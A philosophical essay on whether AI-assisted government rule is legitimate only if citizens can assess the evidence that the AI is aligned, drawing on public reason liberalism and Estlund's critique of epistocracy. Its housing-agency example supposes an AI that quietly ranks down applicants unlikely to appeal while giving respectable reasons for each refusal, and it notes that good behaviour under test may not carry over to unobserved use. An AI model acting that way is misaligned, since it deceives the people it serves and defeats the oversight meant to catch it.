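# Whether legitimate AI-assisted rule requires justification citizens can themselves assess

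## What the question is, and what citizens could be asked to assess

In AI-assisted rule, a public authority uses an AI system to draft, recommend or make binding decisions. For example, a welfare office might use a model to select claims for staff to re-examine, or a ministry might use one to write the first draft of a regulation. A government that rules this way claims, openly or by implication, that its AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues the ends it is supposed to serve, even when nobody is checking.

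Very few citizens could check for themselves whether an AI used in government can be trusted. The evidence is technical and extensive, and private companies hold much of it. Political philosophers have long disagreed about whether a government may coerce people on grounds that those people cannot assess, and AI-assisted rule is a new case of that dispute. Some hold that it is legitimate only if the citizens under it could judge the grounds for trusting the AI. Others think a fair procedure that leaves the judging to competent experts is enough.

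### Legitimacy, authority and public acceptance

Legitimacy here means the moral permissibility of exercising coercive public power, and authority means the moral power to create duties to obey. This usage follows the American philosopher David Estlund. David Enoch, in *On Estlund's democratic authority*, restates it in plain words: a legitimate state may issue and enforce its commands, and may do so because of the process that produced them, while a state with authority can make an act morally required or forbidden by commanding it. The two can come apart. Suppose a state may collect a certain tax, by force if need be, but its demand gives nobody a moral duty to pay. That state has legitimacy without authority. (Other writers use the words differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on political authority lists three concepts that go by that name: a liberty to rule, a power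 to impose duties, and a right to rule. Estlund's "legitimacy" is close to the liberty.)

If a command's permissibility depends on how it came about, then adding an AI to the process could change whether the command is legitimate, even if its content stays the same.

Surveys measure whether people accept the power over them, which the sociologist Max Weber called "legitimacy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* contrasts Weber's descriptive concept of people's faith in a social order with the normative concept of whether the order meets some benchmark of justification. A poll in which 80 per cent of residents trust their city's AI would not show that using it to govern is justified, since the residents might trust it because they wrongly believe that somebody has tested it.

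Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, complain that writers on automated decision systems often confuse perceived legitimacy with actual legitimacy. They point out that the public thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until the companies' misconduct came out. They expect the gap between perceived and actual legitimacy to be wider for automated systems, because people stop questioning what they use every day, because computation looks objective, and because the systems are often proprietary. They would still keep surveys of public opinion, since officials who fear losing public support have a reason to behave better. That seems right, but it doesn't help answer the normative question of whether the use of power is legitimate. Some confusion arises because several theories of legitimacy require power to be *acceptable* to citizens. In those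 theories, acceptability depends on what people have reason to accept, which no poll can establish.

Stone and Mittelstadt also separate legitimacy from accuracy and expertise. Following the philosopher Seth Lazar, they distinguish who may hold a power from how the holder should use it and for what ends. In their example, Smith, a magistrate, may set someone's bail, but Joe, a passer-by, may not, even if he can show that he sets bail more accurately.

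On this scheme, alignment is a matter of ends, but it also bears on who may rule. If the law authorises an agency to house people by need, and the agency's AI pursues something else, the agency is exercising a power that nobody gave it. Its right to rule therefore depends partly on the AI being aligned. It is harder to say whether that right also depends on citizens being able to tell that the AI is aligned.

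The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich has argued that AI raises no new question of legitimacy, because governments use it inside systems that are already coercive, or use it without making the coercion more pervasive. Stone and Mittelstadt reply that a new relation of power needs its own justification whenever the parties or the kind of power changes. They cite COMPAS, a risk score that American courts have used in deciding whom to detain before trial. They say it gave Northpointe, the company behind it, an influence over detention that the state used to hold. Their reply is more convincing when an agency lets an AI write its rules, which introduces something new into policymaking, than when it buys software to sort its post, which hardly gives it a new kind of power.

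### Alignment and the evidence for it

Developers and outside evaluators offer four main kinds of evidence of alignment. Test results record what a system did in situations evaluators set up, some designed to tempt it into misconduct. In studies of a model's internals, researchers look for the computations that produce its behaviour. Records of conduct are logs of what the system did in actual use. A safety argument, which developers often call a safety case, sets out step by step why the other evidence should lead someone to think the system is safe.

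A certifier is a person or body that examines this evidence and issues a verdict others rely on. The work is hard partly because the definition of alignment ends with "including when nobody is checking", and a test is a form of checking. Certifiers must therefore infer behaviour elsewhere from good behaviour under test, and specialists disagree about how far to trust that inference.

### A housing agency and its certifiers

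A hypothetical city has 400 public homes to allot each year and 9,000 households on its waiting list. The law requires the city's housing agency to put those in greatest need first. The agency lets an AI write and apply the rules that turn "need" into a ranking. A board of five examines the AI and certifies it as aligned. One applicant, after six years on the list, learns that she is number 2,300 and wants to know why she should accept that.

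There are four things she might try to assess:

- The reasons for the decision. The rules give more weight to overcrowding than to years of waiting, and they count her present flat as large enough. She can argue with that without knowing anything about machine learning.
- The evidence that the system is aligned, meaning the tests, the studies of internals, the logs and the safety argument.
- The trustworthiness of the certifiers. Perhaps a member of the board owns shares in the company that sold the AI, or perhaps the board has approved systems that later failed.
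- The fairness of the procedure that appointed them: who chose the five, who could object, and whether anyone can remove them.

A good answer on one of these does not guarantee a good answer on the others. If the AI came to favour refusing applicants who are unlikely to appeal, it could still attach a respectable reason to every refusal, and an applicant who looked only at the reasons would find nothing wrong. Being properly appointed is also different from being trustworthy, since a scrupulously fair procedure can select someone incompetent, and a mayor can appoint an honest expert through favouritism.

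The applicant makes a first-order assessment when she judges the evidence itself, by reading the test results and considering whether they support the board's verdict. She makes a second-order assessment when she judges whether the people reporting on the evidence deserve to be believed, as when she trusts the verdict less after learning that a board member used to work for the vendor. What she knows about the appointment procedure can inform this second-order assessment, because a good procedure makes good certifiers more likely. Many people would add that a fair procedure also matters in its own right, as a way of treating citizens as equals.

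Now keep the AI, the board and the ranking the same, and vary only what the board publishes.

- In version A the board publishes all the evidence, several thousand pages of it.
- In version B it publishes only the verdict.
- In version C it publishes the verdict together with its members' dissents, their conflicts of interest and the board's past record.

Version A makes first-order assessment possible for anyone with the skill and the time, but the applicant has neither. She could wait for a university group or a journalist to examine the files, but then she would be relying on someone's word again. She also doesn't necessarily learn more in version A than in version C, because test results don't show who owns shares in which companies. In version C she cannot check the tests, but she can find out that one member of the board voted against certification, and why. In version B she can do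 little more than find out how the city appointed the board, if the city makes that public.

### AI in government now

Governments already use AI in parts of this work. The security researcher Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders wrote in December 2025 that "we are already being governed with AI" (*Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?*, Schneier on Security). They point out that a judge who consults an AI while drafting an opinion may have no duty to disclose it. A litigant who isn't told about the AI could not begin any of the four assessments.

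In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with its own version of Google's language model Gemini. At a demonstration the month before, a presenter had told staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to meeting notes. One staff member said the department had already used AI to draft a then-unpublished aviation rule. The presenter also called most of the text in the preambles to regulations "word salad", a colleague recalled. US agencies set out their reasons in the preamble, so the remark concerns the first item on the applicant's list. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a wider worry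 that agencies will find decisions they reach with AI harder to explain and defend.

SweetREX is closer to the invented agency because it deals with housing rules. In the summer of 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a Trump administration body that promoted AI and deregulation, pitched the tool to the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. The documents in FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describe how the AI analyses every housing regulation and recommends keeping it or deleting all or part of it. Lawyers review the recommendations and staff make the final decision. But the instructions to staff treated elimination as "the default case", and anyone who disagreed had to enter a rationale in a spreadsheet. The tool's reviewer guide, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026), told staff to explain unusual changes "as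 you would to a co-worker", and the language model would work the explanation into the draft. It is unclear whether the housing department ever deployed the tool.

In Britain the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that selects claims for Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, for review. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reports the department's assurance that staff will make all decisions. A month earlier the MP Ben Spencer had asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation each year, what share of those referrals officials upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as sex and race. The reply, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), was that the department does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation". That is consistent with the trial, because a review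 is not yet a fraud investigation. But the reply gave Spencer none of the figures he had requested, which are the kind an outsider would need for a first-order assessment.

*UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) describes a larger plan in the United Arab Emirates to transform half of government operations with AI within two years.

In the American and British cases, officials formally keep the final decision, so the invented agency goes further than they do. But that authority may matter little when the tool sets the default and anyone who disagrees has to do extra work. If staff mostly accept the recommendations, the content of the rules depends largely on whether the tool pursues the ends it should.

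### What the applicant might be entitled to

Philosophers have defended several answers, and they do not all bear on the same item in her list.

- Public reason liberals hold that coercive power is legitimate only if every reasonable citizen has sufficient reason of the right kind to accept it, and some of them add that the reason must rest on standards of evaluation that all citizens share.
- Estlund, whose target is epistocracy, or rule by those who know better, holds that superior knowledge gives nobody a right to rule and that power needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view.
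- Defenders of a duty to explain hold that whoever exercises power owes the people under it an account of how and why, even when the decisions are good ones.
- Defenders of delegation hold that citizens may leave the checking to expert certifiers as long as the procedure that appoints and controls them is fair, in which case version B could be enough.
- A middle view holds that citizens need not be able to judge the evidence but must be able to judge the certifiers, so that version C could pass where version B would fail.

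## Public reason: justification by standards all citizens share

Public reason liberals hold that a rule must be justifiable to the people it binds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Reason* explains that this standard falls between truth and consent. Being correct isn't enough for a rule to meet it, but nobody needs to have actually agreed to the rule. Suppose the applicant rejects her place on the housing list because nobody has shown her that the AI behind it is aligned. Public reason liberals would find it inadequate for the agency to reply that the AI is in fact aligned and her doubts change nothing, or that by living in the city she has consented to how it allots homes.

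### Why disagreement calls for public justification

The American philosopher John Rawls, whose *Political Liberalism* (1993) gave the public reason view its best-known form, started from the claim that free people who reason well will never all agree about religion, morality or what makes a life good. He attributed this to what he called the burdens of judgment, which better education wouldn't remove. Evidence is complex and often conflicting, concepts are vague, and people weigh the same considerations differently, partly because of the lives they have led.

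If Rawls is right, a government that acts on a disputed doctrine coerces many people who have made no mistake in rejecting it. If a city shuts its shops on Saturdays because scripture commands it, the city gives an unbelieving shopkeeper no reason to comply except the threat of a fine, even if it has read scripture correctly. The philosopher Charles Larmore thinks this treats her merely as a means. To respect her, the city would need to act on principles that are as justifiable to her as to those who impose them. Jonathan Quong appeals to fairness instead. He argues that terms of cooperation among free and equal citizens are unfair if they depend on a doctrine some of those citizens reasonably reject.

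Peter (2012), in *Epistemic Foundations of Political Liberalism*, worries that Rawls's own argument will convince only those who already share his politics, and she doesn't think a moral principle such as equal respect is the way to fix it. She argues instead from the possibility of reasonable disagreement, in which two people hold incompatible beliefs and each is justified in holding theirs. If two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers, at least one of them has made a mistake, and both should reconsider. But if both know some meteorology and have studied the same forecasts, they may disagree about whether it will rain tomorrow without either making a mistake, because the data can permit a range of views. Peter mainly has moral and religious beliefs in mind, but judging how an AI will behave when nobody is checking is also much more like forecasting the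 weather than dividing a bill.

### Rawls's principle of legitimacy and his clause on science

Rawls held that people exercise political power properly only when they sincerely believe that their reasons "may reasonably be accepted by other citizens" as justifying what they do. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* quotes this wording, one of several he used.) He applied the principle only to constitutional essentials (the structure of government and citizens' basic rights and liberties) and matters of basic justice, which include the distribution of important resources such as income and wealth. On other questions, citizens and legislators may vote on their wider convictions.

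The rule for allotting 400 public homes seems to fall under the principle, because housing is an important resource and deciding who gets it looks like a matter of basic justice. Rawls might still have left the details of the formula to ordinary legislation, but Quong would require public justification for ordinary laws too, including the formula. Theories that require public justification only for coercion are harder to apply here, because refusing someone a flat doesn't obviously coerce her.

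The claim that an AI is aligned is also largely a claim of fact, while Rawls worried mostly about values. But he saw that people must apply political values to the facts to settle any question, so he added "guidelines of inquiry", rules of evidence and inference that citizens must also share. Under these guidelines, citizens should rely on common sense, plain truths that most people accept, and "the methods and conclusions of science when these are not controversial". They should not rely on elaborate economic theories of general equilibrium if these are in dispute.

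If competent researchers disagree about whether the evidence supports the board's verdict, the verdict is not an uncontroversial conclusion of science. Read literally, the clause on science then forbids the housing agency to rest a matter of basic justice on it. The evidence is also very complicated, which could be a further problem. Badano and Bonotti (2019) point out in *Rescuing Public Reason Liberalism's Accessibility Requirement* that Rawls never made clear whether he excluded the economic theories because they were disputed or because they were complex.

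### Three readings of what makes a reason public

The philosopher Kevin Vallier has sorted the competing accounts of what makes a reason public. He separates reasons from evaluative standards. A reason is a consideration that counts in favour of doing something, and an evaluative standard is a norm for judging whether somebody is justified in holding a reason. "Overcrowding makes children ill" is a reason to rank crowded households higher, while the norm that claims about illness need support from observation is an evaluative standard. The three readings run from the strictest to the loosest:

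- **Shareability.** A reason is public if and only if members of the public regard it as justified for every one of them, by common standards.
- **Accessibility.** A reason is public if and only if all members of the public regard it as justified, by common standards, for the person who offers it. They need not adopt it themselves.
- **Intelligibility.** A reason is public if and only if members of the public regard it as justified for the person who offers it, by that person's own standards.

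Each reading sets a condition that a reason must meet to count for or against a law. Meeting the condition doesn't make the reason decisive. The law is publicly justified only if every member of the public has sufficient reason to endorse it, meaning a reason that favors the law and is not defeated.

The board's reason for letting the AI's ranking bind people is that the tests, the logs and the studies of the system's internals show that it ranks households by need. Under shareability, the board may use this reason only if every suitably informed citizen would reach the same conclusion. If the board voted four to one, and the dissenter is as competent and careful as her colleagues, then informed people evidently don't all reach that conclusion, so the board may not use the reason.

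Intelligibility hardly restricts the board. Citizens need only see that its conclusion makes sense by the board's own standards, and they may endorse the system for different reasons. One resident might trust the tests, while another prefers a machine to the mayor's friends. Vallier favours this reading. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his 2014 book, *Liberal Politics and Public Faith*, he thinks that accessibility excludes reasons central to people's integrity and underestimates how far reasonable people differ.

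But this view admits objections as easily as supporting reasons. A household that believes, on religious grounds, that only a human may judge another's need has an intelligible objection to the AI, and one undefeated objection is enough to rule out a law. Critics therefore suspect that almost no law could be justified. Gerald Gaus, another defender of diverse reasons, replies that people usually prefer an imperfect rule to no rule, so their objections seldom defeat a rule outright. This reply works less well for the housing agency, because the household's alternative to the AI's formula is a formula written by people, which the city could adopt.

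### Badano and Bonotti's defence of accessibility

Badano and Bonotti seek a standard between shareability and intelligibility. They reject shareability because very few reasons would meet it, since the burdens of judgment divide even well-informed, intelligent and well-meaning people. Rawls called "stand-offs" between reasonable citizens the normal case and expected a vote to settle them. Badano and Bonotti reject intelligibility because a public that finds a reason justified only by its holder's private standards has in effect certified that the reason is private.

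Accessibility is a stable middle course only if the shared standards are fairly abstract. Badano and Bonotti take this point from Gaus, who distinguishes levels at which people might agree. In the housing city, residents might agree that overcrowding and years of waiting both matter, or that overcrowding generally matters more. They might even agree on an exact rate of exchange, so that one missing bedroom counts for three years on the list. If accessibility required agreement at that last level, residents with the same facts would have nothing left to disagree about. Sharing standards would then mean sharing reasons, and accessibility would become shareability. Badano and Bonotti give the real example of climate science, whose practitioners share the scientific method but dispute the specific rules for building predictive models.

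Almost anyone could claim to have followed standards this loose. Vallier requires that the person offering a reason "makes no gross epistemic error" in affirming it. He gives no examples, so Badano and Bonotti supply some: ignoring a counterexample to a generalisation on which the reason rests, mistaking a sufficient condition for a necessary one, or forgetting an important value or giving it very little weight.

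The board could make each of these errors. It would be a gross error to conclude that the AI always ranks by need when the board's own logs showed the system pushing down applicants who were unlikely to appeal. It would also be a gross error to infer that the system is aligned because it passed a test that every aligned system passes, which mistakes a necessary condition for a sufficient one, or to certify the system for its average accuracy without considering how it treated disabled applicants. But even if the board avoids such errors, a majority can have an accessible reason to certify while the dissenter has an accessible reason to refuse, so accessibility doesn't decide between them.

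Vallier objects that accessibility excludes much less than its supporters think. Natural theologians, for instance, argue for the existence of God by reason alone, and reason is surely a standard everyone shares. Badano and Bonotti respond by adding the condition that citizens must also agree on where a standard applies. A follower of Kant uses conceptual analysis but denies that it can establish anything about the supernatural, so conceptual analysis applied to God is not a shared standard. They argue that science applied to the natural and social world is a shared standard, because hardly anyone, including religious believers, denies that its methods have force there.

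Badano and Bonotti take their account of scientific standards from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn, who listed five marks of a good theory: accuracy, consistency, broad scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists weigh and interpret these criteria differently without abandoning them. In medicine, some researchers want evidence about a treatment's physiological mechanisms to count alongside randomised trials, but the dominant approaches give it little or no role. Badano and Bonotti think both camps apply Kuhn's criteria, as do economists who build on rational choice and those who build on psychology.

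Evidence of alignment probably fits this pattern better than it fits natural theology. Most sceptics argue that good behaviour under test is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. This objection concerns accuracy and scope, and it relies on the same standards the board uses. Someone could instead hold that no test can show what a machine will do unobserved, which would put the standards themselves in dispute.

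Badano and Bonotti conclude that Rawls was wrong to require uncontroversial conclusions as well as shared methods. Even careful experts disagree about most specific questions that matter to law, such as how fast the climate will change and what adaptation could achieve in a given region. A ban on disputed conclusions would leave governments with only a few generalities to rely on. This is persuasive, but it also makes justification easier for the housing agency, which would no longer need specialists to agree. Its case could enter the argument as long as it had no gross errors, even if most specialists found it weak.

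### Is science only refined common sense?

So far the applicant is no better able to judge the evidence. Badano and Bonotti admit that most lay people cannot tell whether scientists have applied their own standards well. They attribute this to the division of labour, since nobody has time to master more than a few fields. They therefore require accessibility only "in principle", an idea they adapt from the philosopher Christopher Eberle. A normal person could have spent her time and energy learning climate science and then judged for herself whether a climatologist had made a mistake.

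This claim is easier to believe if people already do a simpler form of scientific reasoning. Bellolio (2019) argues in *Quine, Science, and Political Liberalism* that they do. He draws on the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine's thesis that scientific and everyday reasoning form a continuum, with science as the upgraded version. Everyone has what Quine called a "lay flair for evidence". For example, a tenant who suspects that her boiler is faulty turns it off overnight, checks the radiators, and tries again the next day with the windows shut. On Bellolio's view, laboratory scientists do the same kind of thing with far more care, so a complex scientific argument can still be accessible to her.

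Bellolio answers three critics in his article. Bonotti objects that scientists reach consensus only on very general claims, so few scientific reasons would count as public. Bellolio offers two possible replies. One is to exclude only arguments that deny established facts. This would allow rival estimates of sea-level rise but not the claim that the climate isn't changing. The other is to adopt Badano and Bonotti's standard of accessibility.

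Badano objects more fundamentally that Quine's theory of knowledge is itself controversial, and that many psychologists distinguish quick intuition from slow reasoning and think science depends on the latter. A liberal who must avoid disputed philosophy can hardly base the public standing of science on Quine. In reply, Bellolio falls back on the broader claim that the human capacity for inference evolved and is therefore universal. He also cites the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who deny that scientists reason differently in kind from anyone else. They argue that individual scientists are as biased as lay people, and that their results are trustworthy because scientists check and correct one another.

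That reply creates a difficulty for his answer to the third critic, Iván Gómez-Aguilar, who says that liberals must explain why anyone should trust the institutions that supply expert evidence. Bellolio answers that science as a way of reasoning must be kept apart from science as a social institution, and that his argument concerns the way of reasoning. But if Mercier and Sperber are right, the reliability comes from the institution. The applicant may share the board's basic ways of reasoning and still have no idea whether anyone checks the board's work. Bellolio's argument gives her grounds for accepting the method, and she would still need some reason to think that these five people used it properly. (Whether trusted testimony could supply that reason is a separate dispute.)

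Bellolio also says explicitly that ordinary citizens don't have to evaluate the scientific reasons themselves. Officials, legislators and courts must check that those reasons are public, while citizens may argue as they please. The mayor's staff would then have to check the board's case, and the applicant would only need to be capable, in principle, of reasoning that way.

### Public reason applied to algorithms

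Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, applies these ideas to automated decisions. He starts from a gap in the usual calls for accountability, which don't settle whose standards a justification must meet. A bank that turns down a loan by algorithm may owe the customer a justification, and may face a sanction if it is inadequate. But the bank might cite the past success of its machine learning methods to a customer who distrusts machine learning. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards prevail, while anyone with unusual views could defeat even the most accurate and scrupulous system if the customer's standards do.

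His solution is to hold both sides to standards of knowledge and morality that all reasonable people could accept. Imagine a rental agency whose model learned to score tenants from the past decisions of landlords who turned people away because of their religion. The agency cannot defend the scores with public reasons, since nobody could have defended the original decisions that way. If the agency removes the bias, a tenant from the formerly favoured religion may find it harder to get a flat. He has a grievance, but he cannot state it in terms other reasonable people could accept.

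Binns argues that this justification is still needed where a democratic legislature has already regulated the decision, because legislators cannot foresee how a particular system will develop, and having to justify it forces its operators to spell out its goals and limits. The housing law supports his argument. It requires the agency to put the greatest need first, which everybody may accept, but it does not specify whether a box room counts as a bedroom. The AI's rules settle such questions, and they need a justification of their own.

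Binns is less convincing on opacity. He rightly notes that some models are simple enough to interpret and that researchers can explain particular outputs of others without examining their internal workings. If an agency can say only that a neural network produced the result, its justification may fail by default. He then suggests that a system's goals sometimes matter more than how it works. For example, knowing whether a search engine favours popular or authentic results may be more useful than knowing how it finds them. That helps if we can assume the system pursues the goal its operators describe, but the applicant in the housing case doubts exactly this. The agency can say that its AI ranks by need, and every reasonable person may approve of that goal, but the evidence that the AI actually ranks this way is as technical as before.

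### Idealised citizens

Binns, like Rawls, appeals to what reasonable people *could* accept. Nearly all public reason liberals idealise by asking what citizens would have reason to accept if they had better information, reasoned better, or both. Many also assume that these citizens want fair terms of cooperation. Without these assumptions, a law against discrimination would have to satisfy committed racists, and anyone could block a good law out of laziness or spite. So a reason can count as "accessible" even if actual citizens do not understand it.

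The degree of idealisation varies a great deal. The most extreme version imagines perfectly rational citizens with complete information. Gaus is more modest and asks what a person would be justified in believing after a "respectable amount" of good reasoning from her own commitments. Badano and Bonotti also call their idealisation moderate. They assume only normal abilities and a passive grasp of a science, enough to follow experts' arguments but not to add to them. They also accept Vallier's limit on information, which forbids crediting people with reasons based on facts they couldn't possibly have collected. This limit rules out crediting Newton with reasons drawn from Einstein's physics, but not a lawyer alive today, who could have studied it.

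Badano and Bonotti's test doesn't require the applicant to have superhuman powers, but it does require imagining that she had chosen a different career, which is still far from her actual situation. Under Gaus's test, she would think harder about what she already knows and believes, but that would not teach her to read a study of a model's internals.

Even so, the test limits what the city may do. In version B, where the board publishes only its verdict, no amount of study would have let the applicant check the evidence, because it is secret. The possibility that she could have trained as a certifier and joined the board does not satisfy the test, because a seat on a board of five depends on someone appointing her, while learning a science depends mainly on her own efforts. In-principle accessibility therefore rules out secret evidence, though it permits evidence that is very difficult to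 understand. If a vendor withheld its test results as trade secrets, that would be a serious obstacle to legitimacy on this view.

It also ranks the other two versions oddly for a theory that starts from respect for the people under the law, because it prefers the one that helps the applicant less. Version A passes because someone with the right training could look for gross errors in its thousands of pages. Version C fails because it reports on the certifiers but withholds the tests, even though it is the version the applicant herself can use.

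The philosopher Joseph Raz doubted that idealising citizens to any degree could work. If they stay much as they are, hardly any law will be acceptable to all of them. If the theorist idealises them enough, they will consent to whatever principles are sound, so the theorist could ask which principles are sound without appealing to consent. In the housing agency's case, the worry is that "an ideally informed citizen could accept that the AI is aligned" means only that the evidence of alignment is good.

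Accessibility escapes the charge that it is just a requirement of truth under another name. A case for certifying an AI can be free of gross error and still wrong, so the board may offer it as a public reason even when the AI is misaligned. The board also has no public reason to offer for certifying an aligned AI if the only proof of its alignment is in a company's locked files.

The argument from respect becomes weaker. Larmore objected that the Saturday law gave the shopkeeper nothing to reason with, and in practice several thousand pages give the applicant nothing to reason with either. Nicholas Wolterstorff finds it patronising to coerce people on the basis of what an improved version of them would think, and his objection has some force here. The agency would be telling the applicant that she would agree it had a reasonable case if she had the training to assess it.

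Public reason liberals can answer that their aim is fair terms among free and equal citizens, as Quong holds, and was never to imitate consent. On that view, it is not a serious problem that many citizens cannot follow the evidence. The city treats the applicant fairly by relying on methods she accepts elsewhere in life and by hiding nothing from people who can use those methods. This version of the theory is more defensible. It gives her a strong claim that the evidence be open to scrutiny, but no claim that she be able to scrutinise it herself.

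## Estlund's argument that knowing better gives no right to rule

The city might defend its housing board more bluntly by saying that the five members understand AI better than other residents do, so their verdict should settle whether the system's rankings bind everyone. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) rejects such defences even when the experts do know better.

### The case for rule by those who know better

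Estlund took his name for such rule, epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge. He breaks the argument for it into three tenets:

- The truth tenet: there are true standards for judging political decisions, and they don't depend on the procedure that produced the decisions.
- The knowledge tenet: a relatively small number of people know those standards better than others do.
- The authority tenet: their better knowledge warrants their having political authority over everyone else.

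Estlund accepts the truth tenet only in the minimal sense that if a law is unjust, it is true that it is unjust. Someone who denied even this would have trouble making sense of civil rights campaigners, who thought the laws they opposed were wrong whatever the voters had decided. He also accepts the knowledge tenet, at least for the sake of argument. The tenet doesn't require anyone to be infallible, and people can deserve equal respect without being equally good at judging political questions.

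Estlund rejects only the authority tenet. He calls the move from "she knows better" to "she may rule" the expert/boss fallacy, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor may know exactly what would cure a patient, but her right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so rulers need some other basis, and Estlund denies that expertise is enough. Suppose one religion is true and its followers therefore know best how to run the country. If knowledge gave a right to rule, they could rule everyone who honestly doubts their faith, and the doubters would have no grounds for complaint.

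So far this shows only that the authority tenet needs an argument. Lippert-Rasmussen (2012), in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, isn't sure that inferring authority from knowing better is a fallacy, rather than a reliance on a claim about what confers authority that may be false. Either way, Estlund needs a principle that explains why people who know better may not rule on that basis.

### The qualified acceptability requirement

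Estlund adapts a requirement from Rawls. In its rough form, nobody has authority over others, or may legitimately coerce them, "without a justification that could be accepted by all qualified points of view". He later confines this requirement to legitimacy and holds authority to a weaker standard. The requirement is a necessary condition, so a government that meets it might still be illegitimate for some other reason. A justification fails if any qualified point of view could reject it, even if nobody in the country holds that view.

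Estlund has no general test for telling qualified points of view from disqualified ones. In *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003), he says only that a mistaken view can still be qualified and that a view doesn't become qualified merely because somebody holds it. An atheist's objection to a law based on Catholic doctrine counts even if Catholicism is true. The objections of someone who thinks his own race should rule don't count, and neither does the complaint that a law gives too much power to the fairies.

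Enoch complained that Estlund offers little positive argument for the requirement and draws its boundaries ad hoc. In *Reply to Commentators*, Estlund (2009) grants that a general account would be valuable but denies that he needs one, since people can recognise particular goods without a complete theory of the good. For positive support he appeals to toleration, asking how some people could be permitted to coerce others who hold reasonable, conscientious views without any justification those others can accept. This is a fair reply to the charge of bad method, but the lack of a general account still matters in the housing case, where much depends on whether a doubt about a technical verdict is qualified when the doubter cannot follow the evidence.

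Estlund uses an argument for compulsory Bible study to explain how a false view could defeat a justification built on truths. The argument's premises are that Christianity is a truth of the utmost importance and that the state should enforce the teaching of such truths. If both are true, the state should enforce the teaching of Christianity, even if non-Christians dispute them. But the acceptability requirement implies that the second premise is false. The city's argument has the same structure. Even if the AI is aligned, the city needs the premise that an aligned system's rankings may bind people whether or not they could accept that it is aligned.

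The city also cannot exempt the claim of alignment by calling it a technical finding, because the requirement applies to every "doctrine" in a political justification, and Estlund counts factual statements as doctrines. But Estlund allows that a law can be legitimate despite qualified objections to the law itself, as long as some justification for it, such as the procedure that produced it, is beyond qualified objection. The applicant might therefore have a good objection to her ranking even though the ranking is legitimate.

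### Why the requirement must pass its own test

The requirement is itself a doctrine that people use in political justification, so it too must be acceptable to all qualified points of view. This is not paradoxical. A rule that officials must post every rule in public also applies to itself, and officials comply by posting it.

But it does restrict who the qualified can be. Suppose the requirement were that justifications be acceptable to all redheads. Many redheads would find that absurd, and their rejection would bar the requirement from use. The requirement must therefore pick out a group whose members all agree that each of them, and nobody else, can veto a justification. Estlund calls such a group insular. There could be many insular groups. Each member of a closed religious sect might think that only the sect's objections matter, and the sect would then pass the test just as a group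 of reasonable citizens would. Estlund concludes that the requirement must be true as well as acceptable, whereas many readers take Rawls to have hoped that political liberalism could do without claims to truth.

Estlund makes sure the requirement is acceptable by making acceptance of it one of the qualifications. Anyone who rejects the correct version is disqualified for that reason. This is consistent, but it denies a veto to people many would call reasonable, such as a thoughtful resident who believes that only people who understand the evidence should be able to veto the board's verdict. Estlund replies that "qualified" is a technical term that needn't match the ordinary meaning of "reasonable".

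### Invidious comparisons and hidden bias

Estlund uses "invidious comparison" to mean a claim that some citizens have more normative political wisdom than others, offered as a reason for giving the wiser citizens more power. He holds that no such comparison is acceptable to all qualified points of view.

The hardest case for Estlund is John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated citizens extra votes while everyone else keeps one. Estlund grants that nobody can reasonably deny that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely, other things equal. It seems to follow that the educated part of the population would rule more wisely than the rest.

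Estlund's demographic objection to this step is that educated people may also share features that harm their judgement more than education helps it. If graduates are mostly rich, white and male, extra votes for graduates will give more weight to those groups' blind spots. The literacy tests once used in the American South kept many poor black citizens from voting, which deprived the electorate of an important perspective on one of the country's worst injustices.

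A reformer could try to fix this by giving the extra votes only to a sample of graduates that matches the population by race, class and gender, and then by religion and sexual orientation. Estlund thinks the objection survives. The sample might still contain a disproportionate number of racists, which nobody could realistically measure. It might also have a distorting feature that nobody has thought of. His example is that highly educated people might be more sexually frustrated than others and therefore rule with an irrational puritanism. An objector doesn't have to show that such a bias exists. Given the history of arrangements that privileged some citizens over others, the suspicion needn't be crazy or malicious, and he sees no other clear ground for disqualifying it.

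Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, extend the worry beyond university degrees, arguing that a procedure that selects voters by their observed competence will often be biased. Jason Brennan, a prominent defender of epistocracy, replies in *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?* that some forms of epistocracy avoid the objection entirely. One scheme he has favoured elsewhere would poll everybody and then estimate statistically what the same public would choose if it were better informed. This scheme gives nobody extra votes, but it requires citizens to trust the statisticians who make the estimate.

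Brennan also has an argument that doesn't give experts any right to rule. *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*, a blog post about his 2011 article in *The Philosophical Quarterly*, quotes his point that the expert/boss fallacy is to treat expertise as a sufficient reason for holding power. He argues instead that incompetence is a reason for not holding it. If a jury ignored the evidence and convicted a defendant out of boredom, the state would wrong the defendant by enforcing the verdict, because people have a right to have high-stakes decisions about them made competently and in good faith. Brennan thinks voters have the same kind of power over one another, so he would keep uninformed and irrational people from voting.

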